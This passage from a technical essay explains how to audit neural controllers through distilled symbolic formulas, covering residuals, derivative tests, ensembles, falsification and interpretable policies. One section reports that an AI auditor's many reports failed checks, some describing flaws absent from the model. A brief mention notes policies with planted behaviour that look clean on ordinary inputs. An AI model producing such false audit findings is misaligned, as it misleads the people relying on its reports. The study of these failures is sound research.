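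Plotting the residuals against one input at a time can hide a missing term that multiplies two inputs. If the network adds a term $x\,v$ that the library lacks, positive and negative velocities cancel and the average residual is zero at every position. The spread of the residuals still widens away from $x = 0$, so the auditor should look at the spread as well as the average. With 17 inputs there are 136 pairs, and it is more practical to fit a second model to the residuals. Ebers and colleagues do this with four methods, including SINDy, Gaussian processes (flexible interpolators that also estimate their own uncertainty) and neural networks. They advise choosing the method according to its purpose. A sparse formula suits an analyst who wants to understand the missing part, provided its library differs from the original one.

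Small residuals can also hide large errors in slope. Consider the policy

$$\pi(x) = -x + 0.01\,\sin(200\,x)$$

and the surrogate $-x$. No residual exceeds 0.01, and $R^2$ is 0.9998. But the policy's slope swings between −3 and 1, while the surrogate's is always −1. Within 0.0095 of zero, the policy actually pushes away from the centre, so $x$ settles slightly to one side of it.

Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, found a similar mismatch in the fluid-flow surrogates they use to train controllers. One surrogate's predictions had a correlation of 0.9996 for the quantity that the controller should minimise, but only 0.459 for the derivative of that quantity with respect to the action, which the training relies on. They therefore test the derivative separately. They run the full flow simulation twice from states that the surrogate never trained on, once with the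 action slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered, and compare the resulting slope with the surrogate's. They set the pass marks in advance, such as a correlation of at least 0.70.

The same test is easier to run on a policy, because the software that trained the network can also compute its exact derivatives. An auditor who plans to draw conclusions from the equation's slopes, such as how strongly the controller reacts to lean, should compare those slopes directly with the network's derivatives.

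### Fresh states and a second kind of surrogate

Validation states from the same pool as the fitted ones can't reveal a gap in that pool, so the auditor needs states from a different source. For a surrogate fitted to runs, these might be random states from the whole operating range, runs from unusual starting positions, or runs with sudden disturbances. For a surrogate fitted to a grid, runs are the better test because random states rarely fall where the machine operates. If a machine with 17 inputs keeps each of them within a tenth of its range, only one uniformly random state in $10^{17}$ would fall in the region where it operates.

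Kong and Fresca add two precautions that also apply here. If a surrogate fails the test, they test any replacement on new states. They also treat every pass as local, because one of their surrogates passed around a fixed action but failed around the actions that the finished controller used.

Comparing two different kinds of surrogate is another useful check. ORCAID's rules divide the states with straight boundaries, which may combine several inputs. Two such rules can reproduce the switching controller exactly, which no cubic can do. Where a cubic and a set of rules disagree, at least one of them differs from the network, and querying the network once at that state shows which. Agreement is less informative if both surrogates were fitted to the same data. If none of the 3,000 states in that data fell in the fault near 0.9, both surrogates would return $-x$ there.

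ORCAID also has a step that an auditor could adapt. Like DAgger, it refits on states that the surrogate visits, but it keeps only those where the network would have acted very differently. It then groups these states and draws new ones around the centre of each group, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to inputs scaled from 0 to 1. On that scale, the fault near 0.9 is 0.001 wide, so fewer than three in a thousand new states would land in it. Sampling this way helps to fit rules that work broadly, but an auditor should keep the original list of disagreements and look at each one.

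### Searching for the largest residual

Anyone who has the network's weights can search for faults instead of waiting for a sample to hit one. The auditor starts from many random states and moves each one in the direction that increases the squared residual fastest:

$$s \leftarrow s + \eta\,\nabla_s\big(\pi(s) - \hat u(s)\big)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Both derivatives are easy to compute. After a few hundred steps, the auditor keeps the worst state found from any start.

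This helps if the fault has slopes around it. Suppose a smooth network's error near 0.9 is a sharp peak with faint outer slopes, which the search can follow from 0.05 away on either side. A search can then find the fault from anywhere in a region 0.1 wide, while the fault is only 0.002 wide, and 60 random starts have about a 95% chance of finding it. With four inputs and the same widths in each, that region is more than six million times larger than the fault, and about 480,000 starts would give the same chance, compared with three trillion random states.

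The search is useless for the policy as defined above. The residual and its gradient are zero everywhere outside the fault, so a search that starts there never moves. Networks with piecewise-linear units can come close to this. Even in smooth networks, the search may stop at one of the many small bumps in the residual that any imperfect surrogate leaves. The search is still worth running because it takes little compute and returns a specific state that the auditor can examine, but only a certified error bound can rule out a fault.

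### When the members of an ensemble agree

The variance of an ensemble is easy to map over all states, and on the cylinder task in *SINDy-RL* this map would have shown an auditor where not to rely on the surrogate. The 20 cubic members agreed in an S-shaped band around the cycle that the network had produced in the learned model of the flow. In the full simulation, the flow under the surrogate's control left this band and, after about three seconds, reached a high-variance area where the surrogate's commands were weak. The flow then moved into another high-variance area inside the cycle.

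The surrogate's other problem is that it gives weak commands across a wide strip. The map could not have measured this because all 20 members were cubics and shared the problem.

Such members disagree very little on the one-input switching controller. If an analyst fits cubics to resamples of 5,000 states spread evenly from −1 to 1, the members' outputs at $x = 0.05$ have a standard deviation of about 0.0007. They all return about 0.14 while the policy returns 1, so the error is more than a thousand times the spread. Leaving out library functions at random, as *SINDy-RL* does in some fits, widens the spread, but every member is still a combination of the same functions and none comes close to 1. A member without the cubic term returns 0.075, and one without the linear term returns almost zero.

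Rare faults are just as hard to detect with an ensemble. Suppose each member has the form $c\,x$ and three of 3,000 sampled states fall in the fault near 0.9. The members' outputs there differ by about 0.003, but their error is 1.9.

Kong and Fresca make the same argument about the derivatives of flow surrogates. Some methods penalise a controller for entering states where ensemble members disagree, on the theory that disagreement indicates error. Kong and Fresca reject this for their purpose because members trained on the same data can agree on a wrong derivative. They compare the surrogate with the original simulation instead. Their argument concerns shared data, but it also applies to ensemble members that share a library.

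Disagreement among ensemble members works well for finding gaps in the data. Larrañaga, Fasel and Brunton (2026), in *How Low Can You Go?*, use it to decide where to take the next measurement when identifying equations of motion. In their example, an oscillator settles into a circular cycle. On the circle, some library functions take identical values, and the condition number of the library matrix is about $5 \times 10^{10}$. The ensemble members can then differ widely away from the circle, so the analyst knows to sample there. Starting runs at other distances from the centre lowers the condition number to about 10.

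Their method assumes that disagreement rises with error, and it stops when all the members agree. This assumption is reasonable for one of their main test cases, the Lorenz system, whose equations contain only linear and quadratic terms. Agreement would be a poor stopping rule in an audit, because the cubics fitted to the switching controller agree from the beginning.

An auditor who can query the network also has less need for ensemble variance as a stand-in for error. Li and colleagues recommend this kind of sampling when new data are hard to obtain, but querying a network once takes almost no compute and shows the error directly. Ensemble variance is more useful to an auditor who has only recorded runs, or who must decide which slow simulations to run first. The cylinder simulation, for example, can take several seconds to compute the effect of a single action.

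### Using the surrogate to find failures

Even if a surrogate is too inaccurate to support a verdict, an auditor can use it to identify situations in which the controller might fail, then test the real controller there. A wrong guess wastes one test but doesn't affect the conclusion. The distilled equation for the obstacle task would have produced 304 false alarms, and running the network would have ruled out all of them.

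*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* applies this approach to a magnet that a neural controller holds above a coil. Its formula describes how the whole controlled system moves, not the controller's policy, but the logic is the same. An operator sets a reference height, and one requirement is that the magnet settle close to it within two seconds of any deviation and stay there for a second. The search for a violation goes like this:

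1. Run the real system with a random sequence of reference heights and record its motion.
2. Train a neural network on the recordings and distil it into a formula.
3. Use an optimiser to find a sequence of heights that makes the formula violate the requirement.
4. Run the real system with that sequence. If it violates the requirement too, stop. Otherwise, add the new recording to the data and return to step 2.

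The method made ten attempts to find a violation of each of three requirements, with at most ten tests of the system per attempt. It succeeded every time for the first two, after an average of 3.0 and 2.4 tests respectively. Random testing needed an average of 39 or 277 tests for the first requirement, depending on a competition's rules for the inputs. For the third requirement, the method succeeded in six of ten attempts and averaged 4.8 tests, while another tool always found a violation but needed at least 165 tests on average.

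The formula is useful here because an optimiser can differentiate it exactly and search it quickly. The optimiser's suggestions made physical sense, since they changed the reference height so often that the magnet never had time to settle. The researchers discarded some real violations because the optimiser had not finished properly when it proposed them. That makes the comparison between methods fair, but an auditor should keep any failure that the real system reproduces.

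Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use rules from their surrogate to test policies directly. They mirror the region where a rule applies, for example by reversing the sign of a joint angle. They then use the rule instead of the network in the mirrored region, keep the network everywhere else, and compare the average return with that of the network alone. If the return rises by a statistically significant amount, the network was probably choosing poor actions in the mirrored region.

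In 61% of trials on a three-segment swimming robot, the method found an override that improved the return, by up to 4.2%. It found none for an arm that reaches toward a target. A surrogate with only two regions was often enough to find an improvement, even though such a crude model can't be very faithful. The mirrored rule doesn't have to be correct either, because it is a guess that is then tested in the simulator. A true mirror image of the swimmer would reverse all its joint angles and torques, but the method reverses only the selected inputs in the condition. These tests measure lost reward, so a safety auditor would have to count violations instead.

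This kind of search exposes failures that the surrogate wrongly predicts, so the analyst can refit it, but it can miss faults in the network that the surrogate lacks, because the surrogate suggests no test for them. For example, the formula $-x$ gives an auditor no reason to look near 0.9. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the auditor still needs to query the network at states chosen without the surrogate.

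### A blinded test with planted flaws

A study from medicine gives some idea of how often an auditor notices a flaw. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict stroke outcomes and made 24 copies with one flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump at a certain age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, could query the models but not look inside them, and nobody told it that any had planted flaws.

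For each model, the auditor wrote a surrogate formula and a list of problems. The formulas had a median of 128 terms and matched the models with an average $R^2$ of 0.976. The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The required format allowed products of at most two inputs, so a formula could not exactly express a flaw that applied only to patients who met three conditions. The auditor could still find such a flaw by querying the model.

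An ordinary program that searched for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. The people who wrote it knew what to look for, as an auditor of a controller often does. A program can easily search for pushes in the wrong direction, sudden jumps and commands that don't change with a sensor's reading.

Many of the language model's other reports were unreliable. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 60% failed the check that Liu and Yang had specified in advance. Most of those described steps that were real but small, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model it was examining. An auditor should confirm each suspected fault on the network itself before reporting it.

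None of the planted flaws was rare. The affected subgroups made up 6% to 13% of patients, and a random sample of 50 patients would include at least one from a 6% subgroup about 95% of the time. The study therefore tests whether an auditor recognises a flaw that is present in the data, which is easier than finding one that affects a thousandth of the states.

Deliberate concealment is harder to detect than an accidental omission. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *BehaviorGuard* that a policy with planted behaviour can act like a clean one on ordinary inputs. A developer who chooses the surrogate could also pick one that omits a known fault.

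## Is it better to run the equation than to audit through it?

If the equation itself controls the machine, it no longer has to be faithful to a network. The auditor examines the controller that will run, so any term missing from the equation is also missing from the controller. In *SINDy-RL*, for example, the cubic surrogate of an over-trained swing-up network was misleading evidence about the network but controlled the system better than the network did. However, an equation may control the machine worse than a network would, or grow too long for anyone to read.

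### The case against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for running a readable model comes from work on criminal justice and medicine. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful to it. If it were, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and its users don't know when.

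Even a surrogate that closely matches a model can mislead an auditor about which variables the model uses. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the fit depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that age and criminal history both correlate with race, so a score that never uses race could produce the same fit. Similarly, an auditor who has only states with $\omega = -2\theta$ cannot tell from a close fit whether the policy uses $\theta$, $\omega$ or both. Keeping both a model and its explanation also means having two models to troubleshoot.

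Rudin would instead restrict the model's form from the start. She disputes that this usually makes the model less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful measurements. Three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on power failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and researchers gained much more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data.

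She suggests two possible rules for regulators. One would forbid the use of a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, weaker rule would require developers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

These cases are single predictions, so they carry over to control only in part. Position, speed and angle are the kind of meaningful inputs Rudin has in mind, but a slight loss of accuracy can make a controller drop the pole, whereas in a single prediction it stays slight. Whether a trustworthy explanation makes the original redundant also depends on what the auditor wants to know. A surrogate whose forces are 20% too weak still gives the direction of every push. On the simplified pole from earlier, with $\ddot\theta = 16\,\theta - u$, it would apply $16\,\theta + 3.2\,\omega$ instead of $20\,\theta + 4\,\omega$.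 That only just cancels gravity and leaves the pole leaning, so the surrogate should not be used as the controller.

### Fitting a network or training on the task

A developer can obtain an equation to run as the controller in two ways. The first is to train a network, distil it into an equation and discard the network. This worked for the swing-up task but failed badly on the obstacle task, where the regression optimised for agreement with the network instead of for a safe path.

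The second way is to train the formula on the task itself. *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021), an early example, uses a neural network to generate candidate formulas symbol by symbol. Each candidate controls the simulated machine, and its average return becomes the reward for training the generator. This takes 400,000 to 2 million simulated episodes per task, and tasks with several motors also need a trained network to start from.

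*Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cut this to between 500 and 3,000 episodes. Its method, ESPL, starts with a network whose units compute sines, logarithms, products, quotients and similar operations, so the whole network is one large formula. Each connection has a probability of being kept. Gradient descent raises the reward while lowering the expected number of connections, and the connections that remain form the policy.

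They compared it with networks from seven standard training algorithms and with formulas that earlier researchers had fitted to a network's recorded runs. The table gives average returns on six of the eight tasks. Higher returns are better.

| Task | Best network | Formula fitted to a network | Formula trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 1,000 | 212 | 1,000 |
| Rocking a car out of a valley | 95 | 95 | 94 |
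| Swinging up a pendulum | −145 | −1,207 | −152 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 277 | 56 | 284 |
| Hopping on one leg | 2,744 | 47 | 2,442 |
| Walking on two legs | 314 | −111 | 309 |

The fitted formulas did well only on the car, and the two tasks left out of the table don't change that. But this was a weak form of distillation, because the formulas weren't refitted on the states they visit themselves. The formulas trained on the task nearly matched or beat the networks on everything except the hopper, where they scored 11% lower. Those results come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

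The formula for the cart is

$$u = 17.17\,\theta + 1.2\,\omega.$$

The formula contains neither the cart's position nor its velocity, so the controller does nothing to bring the cart back to the middle of the track. After a knock, the cart can keep rolling toward one end while the pole stays upright, and a time-limited test may end before it gets there. Anyone who reads the formula can see this problem, but it can't be seen from the full score of 1,000.

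The longer formulas are harder to audit. For one of the walker's four motors, ESPL found

$$a_4 = -0.28 + \frac{-3.32\,s_{12} + 5.64\,s_3 + 0.29\,s_{22} - 2.46}{3.26\,s_{23} - 1.45}.$$

The denominator is zero when $s_{23}$, a rangefinder reading, is about 0.44. The printed equation would then give an enormous command, but ESPL's division operation returns zero whenever the denominator falls below a small positive bound. The printed equation omits this rule, so an auditor of this controller has to read the code as well as the formula.

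### Sparse polynomials for a fluid-like system

Botteghi and Fasel (2024), in *Parametric PDE Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Differentiable L0-Sparse Polynomial Policies*, kept the fixed library of sparse regression but trained its coefficients on the task. They tested this mainly on a simulated equation for unstable patterns such as those in flame fronts. The controller receives eight sensor readings and one physical parameter $\mu$, and drives eight actuators. A cubic library in nine variables has 220 terms, so the full policy has 1,760 coefficients. Each coefficient has a gate that can set it to exactly zero, and training penalises the expected number of open gates.

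After training, the law for the fourth actuator had six terms:

$$a_4 = \tanh\!\big(-7.524\,m_4 + 0.226\,m_3^2 - 2.128\,m_3m_7 - 2.659\,m_8\mu - 0.691\,m_1\mu^2 - 0.317\,\mu^3\big).$$

For small disturbances, the first term dominates, so the actuator mostly opposes the reading of the sensor at its own position. The other terms add readings from more distant sensors and adjust for the physical parameter.

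The polynomials earned more reward than a neural policy trained with the same algorithm, including under heavy sensor noise and on parameter values that neither had trained on. Outside the training range of $\mu$, the network did far worse. The evidence comes from four random seeds and a network with default settings, so a carefully tuned network might close some of the gap. Still, this is a clear case in which using a readable controller did not reduce performance.

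### Training through a learned model

*SD-DPC* also trains the formula on the task, but it calculates the effect of each coefficient instead of estimating it from trial and error. The method works like this:

1. Record how the machine responds to varied commands, and fit sparse equations of motion that predict its state several steps ahead. Keep these equations fixed from then on.
2. Give the policy every function in its library. Simulate it in the fitted model for 50 or 100 steps from one or two thousand starting scenarios, and add up the cost, with penalties for entering forbidden states.
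3. Differentiate that cost with respect to every coefficient, through all the simulated steps, and adjust the coefficients to reduce it. A penalty on their absolute values pulls the less useful ones toward zero.
4. After every 800 rounds of training, delete the coefficients below a threshold. Stop when three checks in a row delete nothing.
5. Remove the penalty and train the remaining coefficients for another 800 rounds.

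Steps 3 and 4 resemble sequential thresholding, and here too a deleted term never returns. But the coefficients reflect each term's effect on the whole run, whereas least squares would only measure its share of a network's output. The controller for the two tanks kept 6 terms from a library of 22 functions, the one for the oscillator kept 3 from 14, and the one for the obstacle kept 12 from 29. These are the directly trained equations from the earlier comparison, and they beat the network only on the tanks.

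The tank controller also shows what a short formula can tell an engineer. A valve splits the pump's flow between an upper and a lower tank, with levels $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. The share that goes to the lower tank is

$$-4.2401\cos 2x_1 + 4.2429\cos 2x_2,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Since $\cos 2x$ falls as the level rises, the lower tank gets water only when the upper one is fuller. At levels of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, it gets about 76% of the flow. The target level doesn't appear, so only the pump responds to it directly.

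### A stability proof for three terms

The Van der Pol oscillator has position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$, and obeys

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2 - x_1 + u.$$

The controller should bring it to rest at zero instead of letting it settle into its steady cycle. SD-DPC's formula for the force is

$$u = -0.9873\,x_1 - 2.8860\,x_2 + 0.2716\,x_1^2x_2,$$

which the actuator cuts off at −5 and 5. Leave that limit aside for a moment. Substituting the formula into the equation of motion gives

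$$\dot x_2 = -1.9873\,x_1 - 1.8860\,x_2 - 0.7284\,x_1^2x_2.$$

The first term acts like a spring, and the other two act like friction. To prove that the oscillator comes to rest, a control engineer looks for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is positive everywhere except at the target and never rises during a run. The energy of the spring and the moving mass is a natural candidate:

$$V = \tfrac12(1.9873)\,x_1^2 + \tfrac12 x_2^2.$$

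Its rate of change is $1.9873\,x_1\dot x_1 + x_2\dot x_2$. The spring terms cancel, leaving

$$\dot V = -1.8860\,x_2^2 - 0.7284\,x_1^2x_2^2 \le 0.$$

The energy therefore falls whenever the oscillator is moving. The oscillator can't stay still anywhere except at zero, because the spring would set it moving again. So it approaches rest at zero from every starting state.

Now put the actuator's limit back. *SD-DPC* excludes saturation from the proof, and saturation isn't rare here. At $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$ the formula asks for a force of −5.8 and the machine gets −5. A little more algebra recovers part of the result. Inside the ellipse

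$$1.9873\,x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 2.8,$$

the formula never asks for a force larger than 5. The left side is twice the energy, which can't rise, so a run that starts inside the ellipse stays there and the limit never acts. The uncontrolled cycle swings out to positions of about 2, well outside the ellipse. For starts on that cycle, the evidence is that the controller brought the oscillator to rest in all 500 test scenarios, which is encouraging but isn't a proof.

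The proof also assumes that the force changes continuously, while the simulated controller updates it every 0.1 seconds. It uses the oscillator's exact equation too. The engineer doesn't need to know the factor in front of $(1 - x_1^2)\,x_2$ precisely, because the calculation works for any value from 0.2716 to just under 2.886 (it is 1 here). But an effect missing from the equation, such as a delay in the actuator, could invalidate the proof. In these tests the learned models predicted held-out motion over 50 steps with no error above 0.0014, because the data came from clean simulations. A real machine would rarely allow such an accurate model, and making the controller readable doesn't make the model of the machine more accurate.

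### How sharply the controller can react

Some guarantees need no model of the machine, such as a bound on how much a small measurement error can change the command. For a sparse formula, the Lipschitz constant described earlier provides this bound and is calculated by adding up the steepest possible slope of each term. The last column below shows the most that a measurement error of 0.01 could change the command according to that bound.

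| Controller | Certified bound | Steepest slope found | Largest change from an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tanks | 18.4 | 12.0 | 0.18 |
| Oscillator | 16.0 | 9.4 | 0.16 |
| Obstacle | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.003 |

The certified values are at most 1.7 times the measured ones, which is tight enough to be useful, but they hold only inside the region chosen for the calculation. For the oscillator, the two linear terms contribute 0.99 and 2.89 to the bound, and the term in $x_1^2x_2$ contributes about 12.1 because its slope grows with distance from zero. That term partly cancels the linear velocity term, but the bound adds their sizes. An auditor who needs a smaller bound can restrict the region or differentiate the whole formula at once.

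For the tanks, a change of 0.18 is almost a fifth of the command range, so a noisy level sensor could make the pump or valve jitter. An engineer can find that out before running anything, but again needs a model of the tanks to work out what the jitter does to the water levels.

### Adding a limited network

A developer who finds the formula slightly too crude doesn't have to replace it entirely. For the simplified pole, the controller could be

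$$u = 20\,\theta + 4\,\omega + 0.5\tanh\!\big(N(s)\big),$$

where $N$ is any neural network. The network can never change the force by more than half a newton, whatever its weights. That makes the worst-case error part of the design, and nobody has to search for it with a solver. The earlier disturbance argument then applies directly: a pole that starts upright and at rest stays within 0.125 radians of vertical. The drift bound in *SD-DPC* also covers this design, since it holds for any policy within a fixed distance of the formula.

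With a constant limit, the network could hold the pole at a permanent lean. The designer can fix this by making the limit shrink with the lean, say $2\,|\theta|$ newtons. On this pole, a disturbance of at most $w$ newtons can't sustain a lean of more than $w/4$ radians. If the lean eventually stays below some value $M$, the network's contribution stays below $2M$ newtons, so the lean eventually falls below $M/2$. Repeating this reasoning gives $M/4$, then $M/8$, and so on, so the pole returns to upright.

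This design suits tasks where the formula is nearly good enough. A network with enough authority to correct the cylinder cubic near its switch could also override it there.

### A formula behind a safety filter

A filter checks each command before it reaches the machine and replaces any that fail a safety check. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines such a filter with distilled formulas in DeRAN, a control system for mobile phone networks. The paper tests DeRAN on an indoor 5G network with 14 smartphones. In one task, the controller divides radio capacity among three types of traffic.

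DeRAN first condenses 12 kinds of measurement into four quantities with names operators know, such as channel quality and demand. It then fits one formula per type of traffic to a trained network's output. The filter has two stages. First, fixed rules correct any command that breaks a simple constraint, such as shares that add up to more than the available capacity. Then a risk estimator scores the result. If the score is too high, the system repeats a past action that turned out well in the most similar recorded situation.

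The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the system. Rewards in the table are relative to the original network's, and the last two columns show how often a phone missed its speed or delay target.

| Controller | Reward | Missed speed target | Missed delay target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no filter | 1.00 | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| Formulas with filter | 0.78 | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Formulas without filter | 0.62 | 17.6% | 15.8% |
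| Formulas on raw measurements, with filter | 0.58 | 15.2% | 12.4% |
| Small network in place of formulas, with filter | 0.87 | 2.9% | 1.8% |

The formulas missed fewer targets than the original network when the filter was on, but without it they missed the delay target about ten times as often as the network did. A small network behind the same filter earned more reward than the formulas and missed the speed target less often but the delay target more often. So most of the improvement in safety comes from the filter. The formulas make the choice of command readable, but they earned roughly a tenth less reward than the small network. In the other task, which decides when a phone should switch to a neighbouring cell, short if-then rules earned 87% of the original network's reward, and replacing them with a small network gained nothing.

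DeRAN is less transparent than its formulas suggest, because small neural networks compute the four named quantities and another estimates the risk. An auditor who reads that capacity rises with "demand" still has to check what the first network actually measures. The filter's fixed rules can ensure that the shares never exceed the total, because that depends only on the command. Safety is harder to guarantee when it depends on the situation, since an action that was safe in a similar situation last week may not be safe today.

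### Tasks with many inputs

Equations have matched networks mostly on tasks with up to about two dozen meaningful measurements. In ESPL's tests, formulas controlling a walker with 24 inputs scored almost as high as the best network. *BASIL* (2025) reports that compact rules matched deep reinforcement learning on most of its control benchmarks. It found these rules with an evolutionary search that keeps an archive of varied solutions.

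Such searches take a lot of computation because every candidate must control the machine before it can be scored. In *Kozax*, de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2025) save time by running candidates in parallel on graphics processors. To evolve a controller for a two-link pendulum, their program tests 500 formulas in each of 50 generations. They name the computation required as the main limit on harder problems.

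The number of terms limits fixed libraries, a drawback Botteghi and Fasel acknowledge in their method. Wolf, Botteghi and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Efficient Data-Driven Discovery and Control of Distributed Systems*, note that SINDy-RL had shown convincing results only with up to eight state variables and two actions. For larger simulated flows, they compress the states and actions with neural networks, then fit equations that describe the flow in the compressed variables. The controller remains a neural network.

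Camera images are harder still, since no single pixel has a useful meaning. Zheng, Sharan and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning*, first identify the objects in a scene and then search for formulas that use their properties. The resulting policies are simpler than those of earlier symbolic methods. But if the first step misses an object, even a readable formula will act on a wrong description of the scene, so the auditor has to test that step like any other black box.

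A formula can perform well and still be too long to understand. Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can handle about seven items at once. Guo and colleagues report that the average length of an ESPL formula rises from 3 for the cart to 24.6 for the hopper, and they concede that formulas become less interpretable as tasks get more complex. One of the hopper's formulas is a ratio with exponentials of products in both the numerator and the denominator. Although it is explicit, few engineers could predict from it what the leg will do.

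Having many possible actions adds to the difficulty. *ReShap* (2026) prints linear formulas for controllers that choose from a list of actions. The formula for one action in the spacecraft-landing task is still fairly easy to read, since vertical velocity has by far the largest coefficient, although all eight measurements appear. In the video game RoadRunner, the actions are numbered up to 17, and each has its own formula. With logistic regression, the controller picks the action whose formula gives the highest value, so a reader who wants to know why it turned left has to compare all the formulas.
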